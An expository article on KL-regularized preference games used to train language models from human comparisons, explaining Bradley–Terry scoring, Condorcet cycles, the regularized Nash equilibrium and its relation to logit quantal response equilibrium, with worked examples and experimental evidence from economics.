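# KL-regularized preference equilibria and quantal response equilibrium

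## Preference games, reference policies and imperfect choice

A KL-regularized preference equilibrium is a target for training language models on people's comparisons between responses. It is the equilibrium of a game between two policies, where a policy (π) is a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. Each policy produces a response, and a judge picks the better one. A policy's payoff is its probability of winning minus a penalty for differing from a fixed reference policy (μ), usually an earlier version of the same model. At the equilibrium, neither policy can increase its payoff by changing alone.

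Economists had a very similar equilibrium concept decades earlier. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, described players who tend to choose better options, but not always, and who expect the same of everyone else. They fitted the model to experimental data. By 2026, borrowing this concept had become routine. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, for example, state that the penalized preference game has a unique quantal response equilibrium.

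### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward, but nobody knows how to write down a reward for a task like "answer this question well". The usual solution is to infer the objective from qualitative feedback, such as which of two behaviors a person prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to 2011, when two groups proposed it independently. Comparisons are much easier to give than demonstrations, and a judge can compare two pieces of work without being able to produce either.

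For language models the standard recipe turns comparisons into scores. Labelers see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that reads the prompt and one response and outputs a single number, r(y). The Bradley–Terry model links the numbers to the labels:

P(y ≻ y') = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))]

Here P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers response y to response y'. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three responses, X, Y and Z, score 0, log 2 and log 9. Y then beats X with probability 2/3, Z beats X with probability 9/10, and Z beats Y with probability 9/11. The model appeals mainly because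 it needs few scores. With a thousand responses, a thousand scores would determine about half a million pairwise probabilities.

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from a model of human error. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) assume that a judge perceives each response's true score plus random noise and picks whichever response looks better. If the noise is independent across responses and follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The model therefore allows for judges who make mistakes, but not for cyclic preferences, in which A is usually preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

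### Why scores cannot represent cycles

Suppose three judges each have a consistent ranking of responses A, B and C. One ranks them C, A, B; another B, C, A; and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a randomly drawn judge holds each of these preferences with probability 2/3. To represent all three preferences, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which no three numbers satisfy. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that a single person can also produce one when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

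Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, ties aside, scores assigned to responses can match the direction of every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. When they randomly varied the shares of a population holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the populations had a cycle. If judges draw their rankings from certain random models, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

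That last result deserves less weight because real judges agree about a great deal, and a cycle among a thousand responses may involve only bad ones. Liu and colleagues themselves construct a case in which three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them by one to three percentage points.

When the top responses do form a cycle, reward-based training handles it badly. The three responses in the example should get equal scores by symmetry, but sampling noise will leave one slightly ahead, and a model trained to maximize the score will then favor it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) criticizes reward-based training for this and suggests that a uniform distribution would fit the preferences better. One could also restore consistency by keeping a single judge's labels and discarding the rest, which is why Zeng and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry assumption wasteful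 of data.

### The preference game

A preference model estimates P(y ≻ y') directly from a pair of responses, without scoring each one separately. The only requirement is that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1. Developers can train it like any other classifier. It can represent the cycle above, but it doesn't provide a scale on which one response is best, so we need an objective other than maximizing reward.

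Munos and colleagues replace it with a game in which two players pick policies π and π'. The first player receives P(π ≻ π'), the probability that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π', and the second receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The game is constant-sum because the payoffs total 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

An equilibrium policy of this game wins at least half the time against any rival. If Ann must announce her policy before Bob chooses his, Bob can copy her, which gives each of them a win rate of 1/2, so Ann cannot guarantee herself more than 1/2. If Bob must announce first, Ann can copy him, so Bob cannot hold her below 1/2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that, in a two-player constant-sum game where players may randomize, the most Ann can guarantee when she goes first equals the least Bob can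 hold her to when he goes first. Both values are therefore 1/2, and the policy with which Ann guarantees this value scores at least 1/2 against everything Bob could play.

The three-judge cycle works like rock-paper-scissors, except that the stronger response in each pair wins only two times in three. A policy that always answers A therefore loses to C two times in three. A policy that answers A, B and C with probability 1/3 each has win probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 against a rival playing A, which average to 1/2. The average is the same against B and C, and therefore against any mixture of the three. Being preferred at least half the time is thus only a lower bound, and in this example the policy never exceeds it. Liu and colleagues show that when a single response beats every other, the equilibrium is to give that response every time.

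Another advantage of mixing is that the policy can change gradually as the population changes. Munos and colleagues show this with a population of three types, each holding one strong opinion and otherwise indifferent. With equal numbers of each type, the equilibrium gives each of three responses with probability 1/3. If one type shrinks to 30% of the population, the probabilities move to 35%, 35% and 30%. A policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward on the same population always gives one response when that type is slightly rarer than the others, and switches entirely to a different response when it is slightly more common.

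### The reference policy and the KL penalty

The half-win guarantee holds for the preference model's estimates, which come from labels on a limited set of responses. A policy that can produce any text may settle on strange responses that the model wrongly rates as winners. Reward models have the same weakness. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how training can exploit a reward model's flaws until the language model produces nonsense.

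Developers therefore keep the trained policy close to a reference policy, μ. They first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations of good responses, and then freeze a copy to use as μ. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which started from GPT-3, kept the penalty but used the fine-tuned model as the reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this arrangement as typical.

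The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference policy:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / μ(y)]

The sum runs over all responses y, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that gives each response 0.5 has a divergence of 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the reference had given the second response only 0.001, the divergence would be about 2.76, and if it had given that response zero, the divergence would be infinite. Shifting further toward the response the reference already favors, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01, produces a divergence of only about 0.07. Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so training code estimates the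 divergence from sampled responses, adding up the difference in log-probability token by token.

Each player's objective is its win probability minus the penalty strength, τ, times its own divergence from μ. At τ = 0.1, the penalty for the even split in the example equals about 5 percentage points of win probability with the first reference policy and about 28 with the one that gave the second response a probability of 0.001. Munos and colleagues proved that this penalized game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, the KL-anchored equilibrium (π*). They include the penalty because the preference model may be more accurate near the reference policy and because developers may need to stay close to a policy they know to be safe.

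When a policy is held near a reference, reward and win probability can also favor different policies, even if Bradley–Terry describes the judges perfectly. Suppose the earlier answers X, Y and Z have scores 0, log 2 and log 9, and a policy must give X twice the probability it gives Z. The highest average score, about 0.73, comes from answering X two-thirds of the time and Z one-third. Always answering Y scores only 0.69, yet Y beats that mixture with probability 50/99, just over half. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can impose such a restriction softly. The preference game therefore has a different objective from reward maximization, even when preferences contain no cycles.

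### Quantal response

Psychologists studying perception found that people judge large differences reliably and small ones erratically, as when they compare two lights of similar brightness. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace quantal response to this work, by Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and Duncan Luce in the 1950s. Luce's simplest rule makes the probability of a choice proportional to intensity. If payoffs serve as intensities, people choose an option paying 3 over an option paying 1 in 75% of choices. But the rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and it depends on where zero lies. Adding 10 to both payoffs lowers the 75% to 54%, even though the decision is the same.

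The logit rule repairs both. For two options with expected payoffs u₁ and u₂,

Pr(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−precision × (u₁ − u₂)))

In logit choice, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(precision × payoff). The precision sets how sharply choice follows payoff, and at a precision of zero the chooser picks uniformly at random. With two options, if option 1 is worth 1 unit more than option 2, the chooser takes it 55% of the time at a precision of 0.2 and 88% of the time at a precision of 2. If the gap is 5 units, these figures rise to 73% and 99.995%. Errors never disappear, but they become rarer as the payoff lost by making them grows.

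This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with payoffs in place of scores, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In a reward model the logistic curve describes the judges who label responses, whereas in quantal response it describes the players. The players in a preference game are the policies being trained, and they can follow a logit rule even though the game does not assume that the judges' preferences fit Bradley–Terry.

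In a game, a player's payoffs depend on what the others do, and the others err too. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player responds noisily to correct beliefs about the others' noisy behavior. A QRE is a fixed point of the quantal response rule, meaning that if the players' beliefs match the equilibrium choice probabilities, the rule returns those same probabilities.

A congestion game from Goeree and colleagues illustrates the fixed point, here with the logit rule in place of their Luce ratio. Two players each choose a location. Location 2 always pays 0.5. Location 1 pays 5/3 − p, where p is the probability that the other player goes there. Even if the other player is certain to go there, it pays 0.67, so in the Nash equilibrium both players always choose it. With a precision of 2, if each player expects the other to choose either location with equal probability, each goes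 to location 1 about 79% of the time, more often than expected. If each expects 79%, location 1 is less attractive and each goes there about 68% of the time, less often than expected. Expectations match behavior only at about 71%, which is the QRE. At a precision of 20, the QRE probability rises to about 98%.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such a fixed point always exists, and that the logit version approaches Nash equilibrium as the error goes to zero. The usual forms of QRE also obey monotonicity, meaning that players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones. Monotonicity limits the mistakes the theory allows, and economists rely on it when they fit QRE to laboratory play.

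The KL-anchored equilibrium has the logit form with precision 1/τ, except that each response's exponential term is multiplied by that response's probability under μ. If μ were uniform, the two would be the same. Economists devised the logit formula to describe how people fall short of the best choice, but here it defines what developers train a model to do, and the meaning of the KL penalty is not obvious. The penalty may represent noisy rationality, in which case τ measures how imperfectly the players respond to their payoffs. It may represent conservatism, in which case it discourages leaving familiar behavior for responses where the preference model may be wrong. Or it may represent prior knowledge, in which case μ already contains information about which responses are sensible, and the preferences revise it.

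## The equilibrium formula and what follows from it

The three readings interpret a single formula, which follows from the players' payoffs in a few lines of algebra. When one player picks π and the other picks π', Munos and colleagues give the player using π a regularized payoff of

P(π ≻ π') − τKL(π‖μ) + τKL(π'‖μ)

The last term, the rival's penalty, is new. The player cannot control it, so it does not affect the best choice of π, but it keeps the game constant-sum because each player's penalty is added to the other's payoff.

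Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, and μ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Without a penalty, the only Nash equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3, as in the three-judge cycle.

### The best reply to a fixed rival

Hold the rival's policy π' fixed, and write P(y ≻ π') for the win rate of response y, its probability of beating a response drawn from π'. Leaving out the rival's penalty, the player wants to maximize

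Σ π(y) [P(y ≻ π') − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))]

Now consider a candidate policy:

π̂(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives P(y ≻ π') = τ log(π̂(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, μ cancels and the objective becomes

τ log Z − τKL(π‖π̂)

Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π̂, so π̂ is the unique best reply. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with that response's win rate, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

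Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that reward-based training with a KL penalty has a solution of the same form, with the score r(y) in place of the win rate. In both cases the right-hand side contains only known quantities. If the rival in the example plays μ, A wins with probability 0.56, B with 0.35 and C with 0.59. At τ = 0.1, the best reply then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.777, 0.048 and 0.175.

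### From best reply to equilibrium

At an equilibrium each policy is the best reply to the other. When both players use the same policy π*, this means

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". This is the formula for the KL-anchored equilibrium. The policy now appears on both sides, so the formula lets us check a proposed answer but doesn't directly produce one.

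Repeatedly replacing a policy with its best reply may not work either. Starting from μ at τ = 0.1, the first best reply is (0.777, 0.048, 0.175), the next is (0.303, 0.036, 0.661), and the one after that is (0.077, 0.736, 0.187). Each step changes the policy too much, and the most probable response keeps moving around the cycle. Training algorithms for this game take smaller steps. The table gives the policies that satisfy the formula and each response's win rate against them.

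| Penalty strength | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ → ∞ (π* = μ) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.560 | 0.350 | 0.590 |
| τ = 1 | 0.630 | 0.258 | 0.112 | 0.544 | 0.345 | 0.611 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.302 | 0.467 | 0.439 | 0.594 |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.346 | 0.314 | 0.340 | 0.492 | 0.498 | 0.510 |
| τ → 0 (Nash) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

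In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, every response in use has the same win rate. Here the win rates differ, but the win rate minus τ log(π*(y)/μ(y)) is the same for every response. At τ = 0.1, C is about three times as common as under μ, so this adjustment subtracts 0.111 from its win rate. A and B are rarer than under μ, so it adds 0.017 and 0.045 to theirs. All three adjusted win rates are 0.484, so moving probability from one response to another gains nothing.

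The equilibrium policy can still lose to a rival that isn't penalized. At τ = 0.1, a rival that always answers C beats π* 59.4% of the time. If the penalty applies to the rival too, always answering C is worse than playing π*. Its divergence from μ is log 10, so the penalty is 0.230 and the payoff falls to 0.364, while π* gets 0.5 minus a penalty of 0.016, or 0.484. An unpenalized equilibrium is guaranteed to win at least half the time, but here that guarantee applies only to payoffs that include the penalties.

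### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

A player's win probability is linear in its own policy and the KL divergence is convex, so the player's payoff is concave in that policy. Munos and colleagues can therefore prove that an equilibrium exists by applying a 1958 theorem by Maurice Sion, which extends von Neumann's minimax theorem to payoffs of this kind.

Uniqueness takes a little more work. Suppose two policies, π₁ and π₂, both satisfied the formula. Take the logarithm of each version and subtract:

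τ log[π₁(y)/π₂(y)] = P(y ≻ π₁) − P(y ≻ π₂) + constant

Multiply both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over all responses. The constant drops out because each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The left side becomes τ[KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁)], and the right side becomes

P(π₁ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁)

A policy beats itself half the time, so the first two terms total 1. The last two also total 1, because one of the two policies must win. The right side is therefore zero. Divergences are never negative, so both divergences on the left must be zero, which means π₁ and π₂ are the same policy.

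Munos and colleagues apply this cancellation to pairs of policies, which also rules out equilibria where the two players behave differently. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) uses a different proof for games with an entropy penalty. It adds up each player's divergence from its own logit reply and shows that the total is a strictly convex function of the policies, so it has at most one minimum. One step of that proof also relies on the zero-sum property.

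Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that the game still has a symmetric equilibrium with value 1/2 when the KL penalty is replaced by any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward at least as fast as some quadratic. The exponential formula, however, is specific to KL. A chi-squared penalty, for example, would give a different formula, without the link to logit choice.

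### When the formula is a quantal response equilibrium

If μ is uniform over n responses, every μ(y) equals 1/n. This common factor disappears when the probabilities are rescaled, which leaves

π*(y) ∝ exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

When μ is uniform, the equilibrium is exactly the logit quantal response equilibrium of the preference game, with precision 1/τ. The divergence from a uniform policy equals log n minus the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, so penalizing the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. In the three-response example, a uniform μ would make π* uniform at every penalty strength, so all the variation in the table comes from the unequal probabilities in μ.

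Language models are never trained toward a uniform reference, since almost every random string of tokens is gibberish. For any other μ, the reference probability can move inside the exponential:

π*(y) ∝ exp([P(y ≻ π*) + τ log μ(y)] / τ)

This is again a logit equilibrium with precision 1/τ, but of a modified game in which τ log μ(y) is added to the payoff of each response y. Because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, the added term acts as a penalty, which is larger for responses that are rarer under μ. At τ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.051 for A, 0.120 for B and 0.230 for C. Subtracting them from the win rates leaves 0.416, 0.318 and 0.364. A now ranks first, C second and B third, which matches their order in π*.

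Each KL-anchored equilibrium is a logit equilibrium of a modified game, but the modified game changes with τ. Economists hold the payoffs fixed when they vary the precision of a quantal response equilibrium. Here, lowering τ raises the precision and also shrinks the charges. If the charges stayed at their τ = 0.1 values while the precision rose, play would approach a Nash equilibrium of the modified game instead of the original one.

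The difference also appears in the random errors behind quantal response. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes a player who adds a random shock to each action's expected payoff and picks the action with the highest total. As with the judges in the Bradley–Terry model, independent shocks from the same Gumbel distribution produce the logit rule. The same process produces the KL-anchored equilibrium if τ log μ(y) is also added to each response's payoff, or equivalently if the shocks have unequal means. The standard definition excludes unequal means. The 2005 paper requires every shock to average zero, and *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) requires the same average for every action.

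The restriction matters because unequal means can produce almost any behavior. Any policy ν that gives every response some probability is the equilibrium when μ(y) is proportional to ν(y) exp(−P(y ≻ ν)/τ). The formula therefore predicts behavior only if μ is known in advance, as it is in training.

In one loose sense, π* is still a quantal response equilibrium of the original game. Haile and colleagues prove that shocks with equal means can also reproduce any behavior that gives every action some probability, provided their distributions may differ in other ways across actions. Under that definition π* qualifies, but so does every other policy that gives every response some probability. The comparison is therefore informative only for the logit version or another restricted version.

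### How monotonicity fails

Goeree and colleagues propose such a restriction, which they call regular quantal response equilibrium. It requires that choice probabilities change continuously with payoffs, that every action have some chance of being chosen, that raising an action's payoff make that action more likely, and that the choices obey monotonicity. As long as μ gives every response some probability, the KL-anchored equilibrium meets all of these requirements except monotonicity.

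The table shows that the policy can choose an answer with a higher win rate less often. At τ = 0.1, C has the highest win rate, 0.594 against 0.467 for A, but the policy answers A about 51% of the time and C 30%. At τ = 1, C has the highest win rate and B the lowest, but the policy answers B more than twice as often as C.

The formula says exactly when this happens. A response y with a higher win rate than y' is nevertheless chosen less often if

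P(y ≻ π*) − P(y' ≻ π*) < τ log[μ(y')/μ(y)]

At τ = 0.1, C's advantage over A is 0.128. The reference policy makes A six times as likely as C, so C would need an advantage of 0.1 × log 6, or 0.179, to become as likely as A. Win rates cannot differ by more than 1, so at this penalty strength no preference can reverse a reference ratio above e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1.

In this example, the problem gets worse in one respect as the penalty weakens. At τ = 0.01, A has the lowest win rate of the three but is still the most common response. The probabilities are nearly equal by then, so the error is small, but A remains more common than C at every positive τ. For C to become as common as A, its advantage over A would have to reach τ log 6. In this cycle, C has an advantage that large only when A is more common than B. But if A and C were equally common at that point, the formula would make B more common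 than A, which is a contradiction.

Monotonicity does hold in a weaker form, because the ratio π*(y)/μ(y) always rises with the win rate. Preferences therefore determine which responses become more common than under the reference policy μ. At τ = 0.1, C is 3.02 times as common as under μ, A 0.84 times and B 0.64 times, which is the same order as their win rates. Someone who sees only the final policy and doesn't know μ cannot recover that order.

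### How researchers describe the correspondence

Research on games drew the connection to quantal response before preference games were used for language models. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that play well but still play like people. For the board game Diplomacy, they penalized each player's divergence from an imitation policy trained to predict human moves. They say that their algorithm approaches a quantal response equilibrium when this policy is uniform for every player, and they describe the general method as "a generalization that takes into account a human-learned prior".

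Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*. They use "quantal response equilibrium" to mean the logit version, which they define as a Nash equilibrium with an entropy bonus. Their algorithm pulls play toward a policy they call a magnet. A uniform magnet leads to a quantal response equilibrium, and they classify penalties toward a non-uniform policy under "other regularized solution concepts".

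Work on language models has blurred this distinction. Munos and colleagues call π* the Nash equilibrium of a regularized preference model and do not cite McKelvey and Palfrey. Calandriello and colleagues give the fixed-point formula and also call its solution a Nash equilibrium. Lee and colleagues trace the idea of making an equilibrium more robust through regularization back to McKelvey and Palfrey, but do not say that the two equilibria are identical. Horwitz and colleagues call π* a quantal response equilibrium whenever μ gives every response nonzero probability.

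Jacob and colleagues and Sokota and colleagues use the accurate wording. Horwitz and colleagues give the right formula, in which the equilibrium's logits (unnormalized log-probabilities) equal the reference policy's logits plus the win rates divided by the penalty strength. But an ordinary logit equilibrium has no reference logits. Their label would be harmless in a proof that uses only existence and uniqueness, but it would mislead a reader who assumed it implied monotonicity.

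### What happens as the penalty grows or vanishes

As the penalty weight τ grows, the equilibrium approaches the reference policy μ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the exponential factor in the formula lies between 1 and exp(1/τ), and this upper bound tends to 1. At τ = 1, every probability in the example is within 0.042 of its value under μ.

A preference game can have many Nash equilibria, and the reference policy μ can affect which one the regularized equilibrium approaches as the penalty strength τ falls to zero. Suppose A and B are two paraphrases that judges like equally, and both beat C with probability 0.8. Then every mixture of A and B is a Nash equilibrium. The μ used before makes A twice as common as B, and the formula preserves that ratio at every τ because A and B always have equal win rates. As τ falls to zero, C disappears and the policy approaches 2/3 A and 1/3 B. A uniform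 μ would have led to an even split.

In general, π* approaches the Nash equilibrium closest to μ, in the sense of having the smallest KL(π‖μ). The proof is short when there are finitely many responses and μ gives each of them some probability. Let ν be any policy that is a Nash equilibrium without the penalty. Since π* is a best reply to itself in the penalized game, switching to ν cannot help:

1/2 − τKL(π*‖μ) ≥ P(ν ≻ π*) − τKL(ν‖μ)

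A Nash equilibrium ν wins at least half the time against any policy, so P(ν ≻ π*) ≥ 1/2. It follows that KL(π*‖μ) ≤ KL(ν‖μ), so π* is at least as close to μ as any Nash equilibrium at every penalty strength τ. In the three-response cycle, the divergence from μ is 0.162 for π* at τ = 0.1 and 0.241 for the uniform Nash equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to a policy that always gives a single response y, whose divergence from μ is log(1/μ(y)). It shows that y beats π* with probability at most 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y)). This bound falls to 1/2 as τ falls to zero, so no response beats the limiting policy more than half the time. The limiting policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is still at least as close to μ as any other Nash equilibrium.

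A mixture of two Nash policies also wins at least half the time against every response, so the Nash policies form a convex set. KL(π‖μ) is strictly convex in π, so it has only one minimum on that set. The policy π* must therefore approach this single equilibrium closest to μ, called the information projection of μ onto the set.

For a uniform μ, the closest equilibrium is the one with the highest entropy. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game, the logit equilibrium selects a single Nash equilibrium as errors vanish. In a preference game, the selected equilibrium is always the one with the highest entropy, whereas a KL-anchored equilibrium can lead to a different one, depending on μ.

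Experiments on small games with known equilibria agree with this, including in some settings that the short proof does not cover. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, tested R-NaD, the training method behind the Stratego-playing program DeepNash. R-NaD penalizes distance from a reference policy but periodically resets that reference to the current policy. Starting from a uniform reference, it reached the highest-entropy equilibrium in all 162 randomly generated games where both it and CFR⁺ converged. CFR⁺, which averages past strategies instead of using a reference policy, usually reached a less evenly mixed equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, equilibria differ in how often the first player bluffs with the jack. The bluffing rate is 20.1% in the highest-entropy equilibrium, and R-NaD reached 18.0%.

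In a follow-up, *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026), Leal used this effect to select equilibria deliberately, setting the initial reference to a chosen equilibrium and then running R-NaD. Across five games, the policy ended an average of 0.007 from the requested probability. The method did worse near the edge of one game's set of equilibria, where a request for 0.32 produced about 0.19. Runs with 75 other reference policies that were not equilibria ended close to the information projection, with an average error of 0.012. Leal draws a parallel to language models, where developers usually justify the same penalty as a way to keep training stable.

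Even without a penalty, the equilibrium that training reaches can depend on the policy it started from. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) studies preference games in which at least one equilibrium gives every response positive probability. It identifies the only possible limit of its algorithm as a KL projection of the starting policy onto the set of equilibria, so a uniform start again leads to the equilibrium with the highest entropy.

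### Games that are not constant-sum

The best-reply formula holds in any game with a KL penalty because its derivation treats the rival as fixed, but the equilibrium need not be unique. In the proof above, the win probabilities canceled because one player's gain was the other's loss. When players can gain together, the corresponding sum can be positive and balance the divergences on the other side.

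A coordination game shows how. Two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Their reference policies give A a probability of 0.6, and τ is 0.25. If each expects the other to choose A with probability p, the formula gives

p = 0.6 exp(p/0.25) / [0.6 exp(p/0.25) + 0.4 exp((1 − p)/0.25)]

Three values of p satisfy this equation: about 0.987, 0.397 and 0.035. At p ≈ 0.035, both players choose B more than 96% of the time, although both reference policies favor A. Each expects the other to choose B, and the reward for matching outweighs the KL penalty. A strong enough penalty would leave only one equilibrium, but with a weak one, the equilibrium the players reach depends on their expectations or on the path that learning takes.

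Letting τ fall to zero then identifies a single equilibrium only if one also specifies which solution to follow. Economists usually follow the principal branch, the path that starts at the unique solution at very low precision and is traced continuously as precision rises. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* shows which Nash equilibrium this path reaches in two-player, two-action coordination games.

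What researchers can prove about human-like play also depends on whether the game is two-player and zero-sum. Jacob and colleagues prove that their algorithm stays close to the imitation policy even in games like Diplomacy, which has seven players who can gain by cooperating. The limit they prove on the distance from that policy is inversely proportional to the penalty strength. Their proof that a weak penalty brings play close to a Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games.

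## First view: the penalty as noisy rationality

If the KL penalty represents noisy rationality, 1/τ measures how precisely a policy responds to its win rates, and a policy with a larger τ makes more mistakes.

There is a good case for building mistakes into an equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues begin their primer by noting that most people will admit to making mistakes, and that people in sport, business and politics also adjust to the mistakes they expect from others. In a game these adjustments can add up, because even a small chance that one player will make a mistake can change what the other should do. In the centipede game, two players take turns to grab the larger share of a pot or pass it on. If A grabs at once, A gets $4 and B gets $1. If A passes and B grabs, A gets $2 and B gets $8. The number of turns is fixed, so whoever moves last should grab, the player before should grab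 to prevent that, and so on back to A, who should grab immediately. In the laboratory, fewer than 10% of first movers do. If the pot keeps doubling, A could grab $16 on the next turn, so passing is worthwhile for A if B has more than a one-in-seven chance of passing too.

Noise can't explain every behavior under quantal response, because players make an error less often the more it lowers their payoff. Economists don't agree on what the noise is. It may be bounded rationality, or something affecting the player's payoff that the experimenter cannot see. Goeree and colleagues say the second interpretation is more common in economics.

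### Matching pennies

The clearest evidence comes from games where Nash equilibrium makes an odd prediction. In a matching pennies game that Jack Ochs studied in 1995, one player chooses up or down and the other chooses left or right. The row player earns X for up-left and 1 for down-right, and the column player earns 1 in the other two cases. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities must keep the other indifferent between their two choices. The column player's payoffs never change, so the row player should choose up half the time whatever X is. Only the column player's probabilities should change, with right chosen 50%, 80% and 90% of the time when X is 1, 4 and 9.

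In Ochs's experiments, row players chose up more often when up paid more. Sixteen people played each game for 56 to 64 rounds with randomly changing partners. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) starts from these results. A logit equilibrium produces the same pattern. With a precision of 2, the row player chooses up 50%, 72% and 86% of the time in the three games. The column player responds by choosing right more often, but not reliably enough to offset the larger prize.

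McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the precision for several earlier experiments by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. In matching pennies, the resulting equilibrium fits the choices much better than Nash equilibrium does. But in Ochs's games, it predicts that row players respond to their own prize more strongly than they did.

### When the stakes go up

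McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found a bigger problem in 2000 when they changed the size of the payoffs. The logit rule multiplies payoffs by precision, so if a person's precision is fixed, paying them four times as much should have the same effect as quadrupling their precision. They ran four matching pennies games at Caltech with 12 people in each session. The table gives averages of the session results that Goeree and colleagues report. Its last two columns show the precision, per penny, at which the logit rule would produce each player's average behavior given what the other player did.

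| Game | Row's prizes (up-left, down-right) | Column's prize | Up | Left | Row's implied precision | Column's implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 10 | 10 | 0.642 | 0.227 | 0.046 | 0.43 |
| B | 90, 10 | 40 | 0.630 | 0.245 | 0.037 | 0.11 |
| C | 360, 40 | 40 | 0.593 | 0.255 | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| D | 40, 10 | 10 | 0.550 | 0.325 | 0.032 | 0.73 |

No single precision comes close to fitting both players, because the column player's is between 3 and 24 times the row player's. (Game D had only two sessions, so its figures are rough.) Precision also falls when pay rises. Quadrupling the column player's prize between games A and B cuts the implied precision to a quarter, and quadrupling the row player's prizes between B and C cuts it to about a sixth. With precision fixed at 0.05 for both players, the equilibrium share of up would rise from 72% in game B to 86% in game C, but the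 observed share fell slightly. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber reported that the payoff-magnitude effects they had predicted were missing, and looked for an explanation in differences between subjects.

Goeree and colleagues proposed risk aversion instead. In their model, a prize of x is worth x^(1−r). A person with r = 0 cares only about average winnings, and the larger r is, the faster the value of extra money falls as the prize grows. With r = 0.43, quadrupling a prize multiplies its value by only about 2.2. At their fitted parameters, raising the row player's prizes between games B and C makes that player's response sharper but barely changes the equilibrium.

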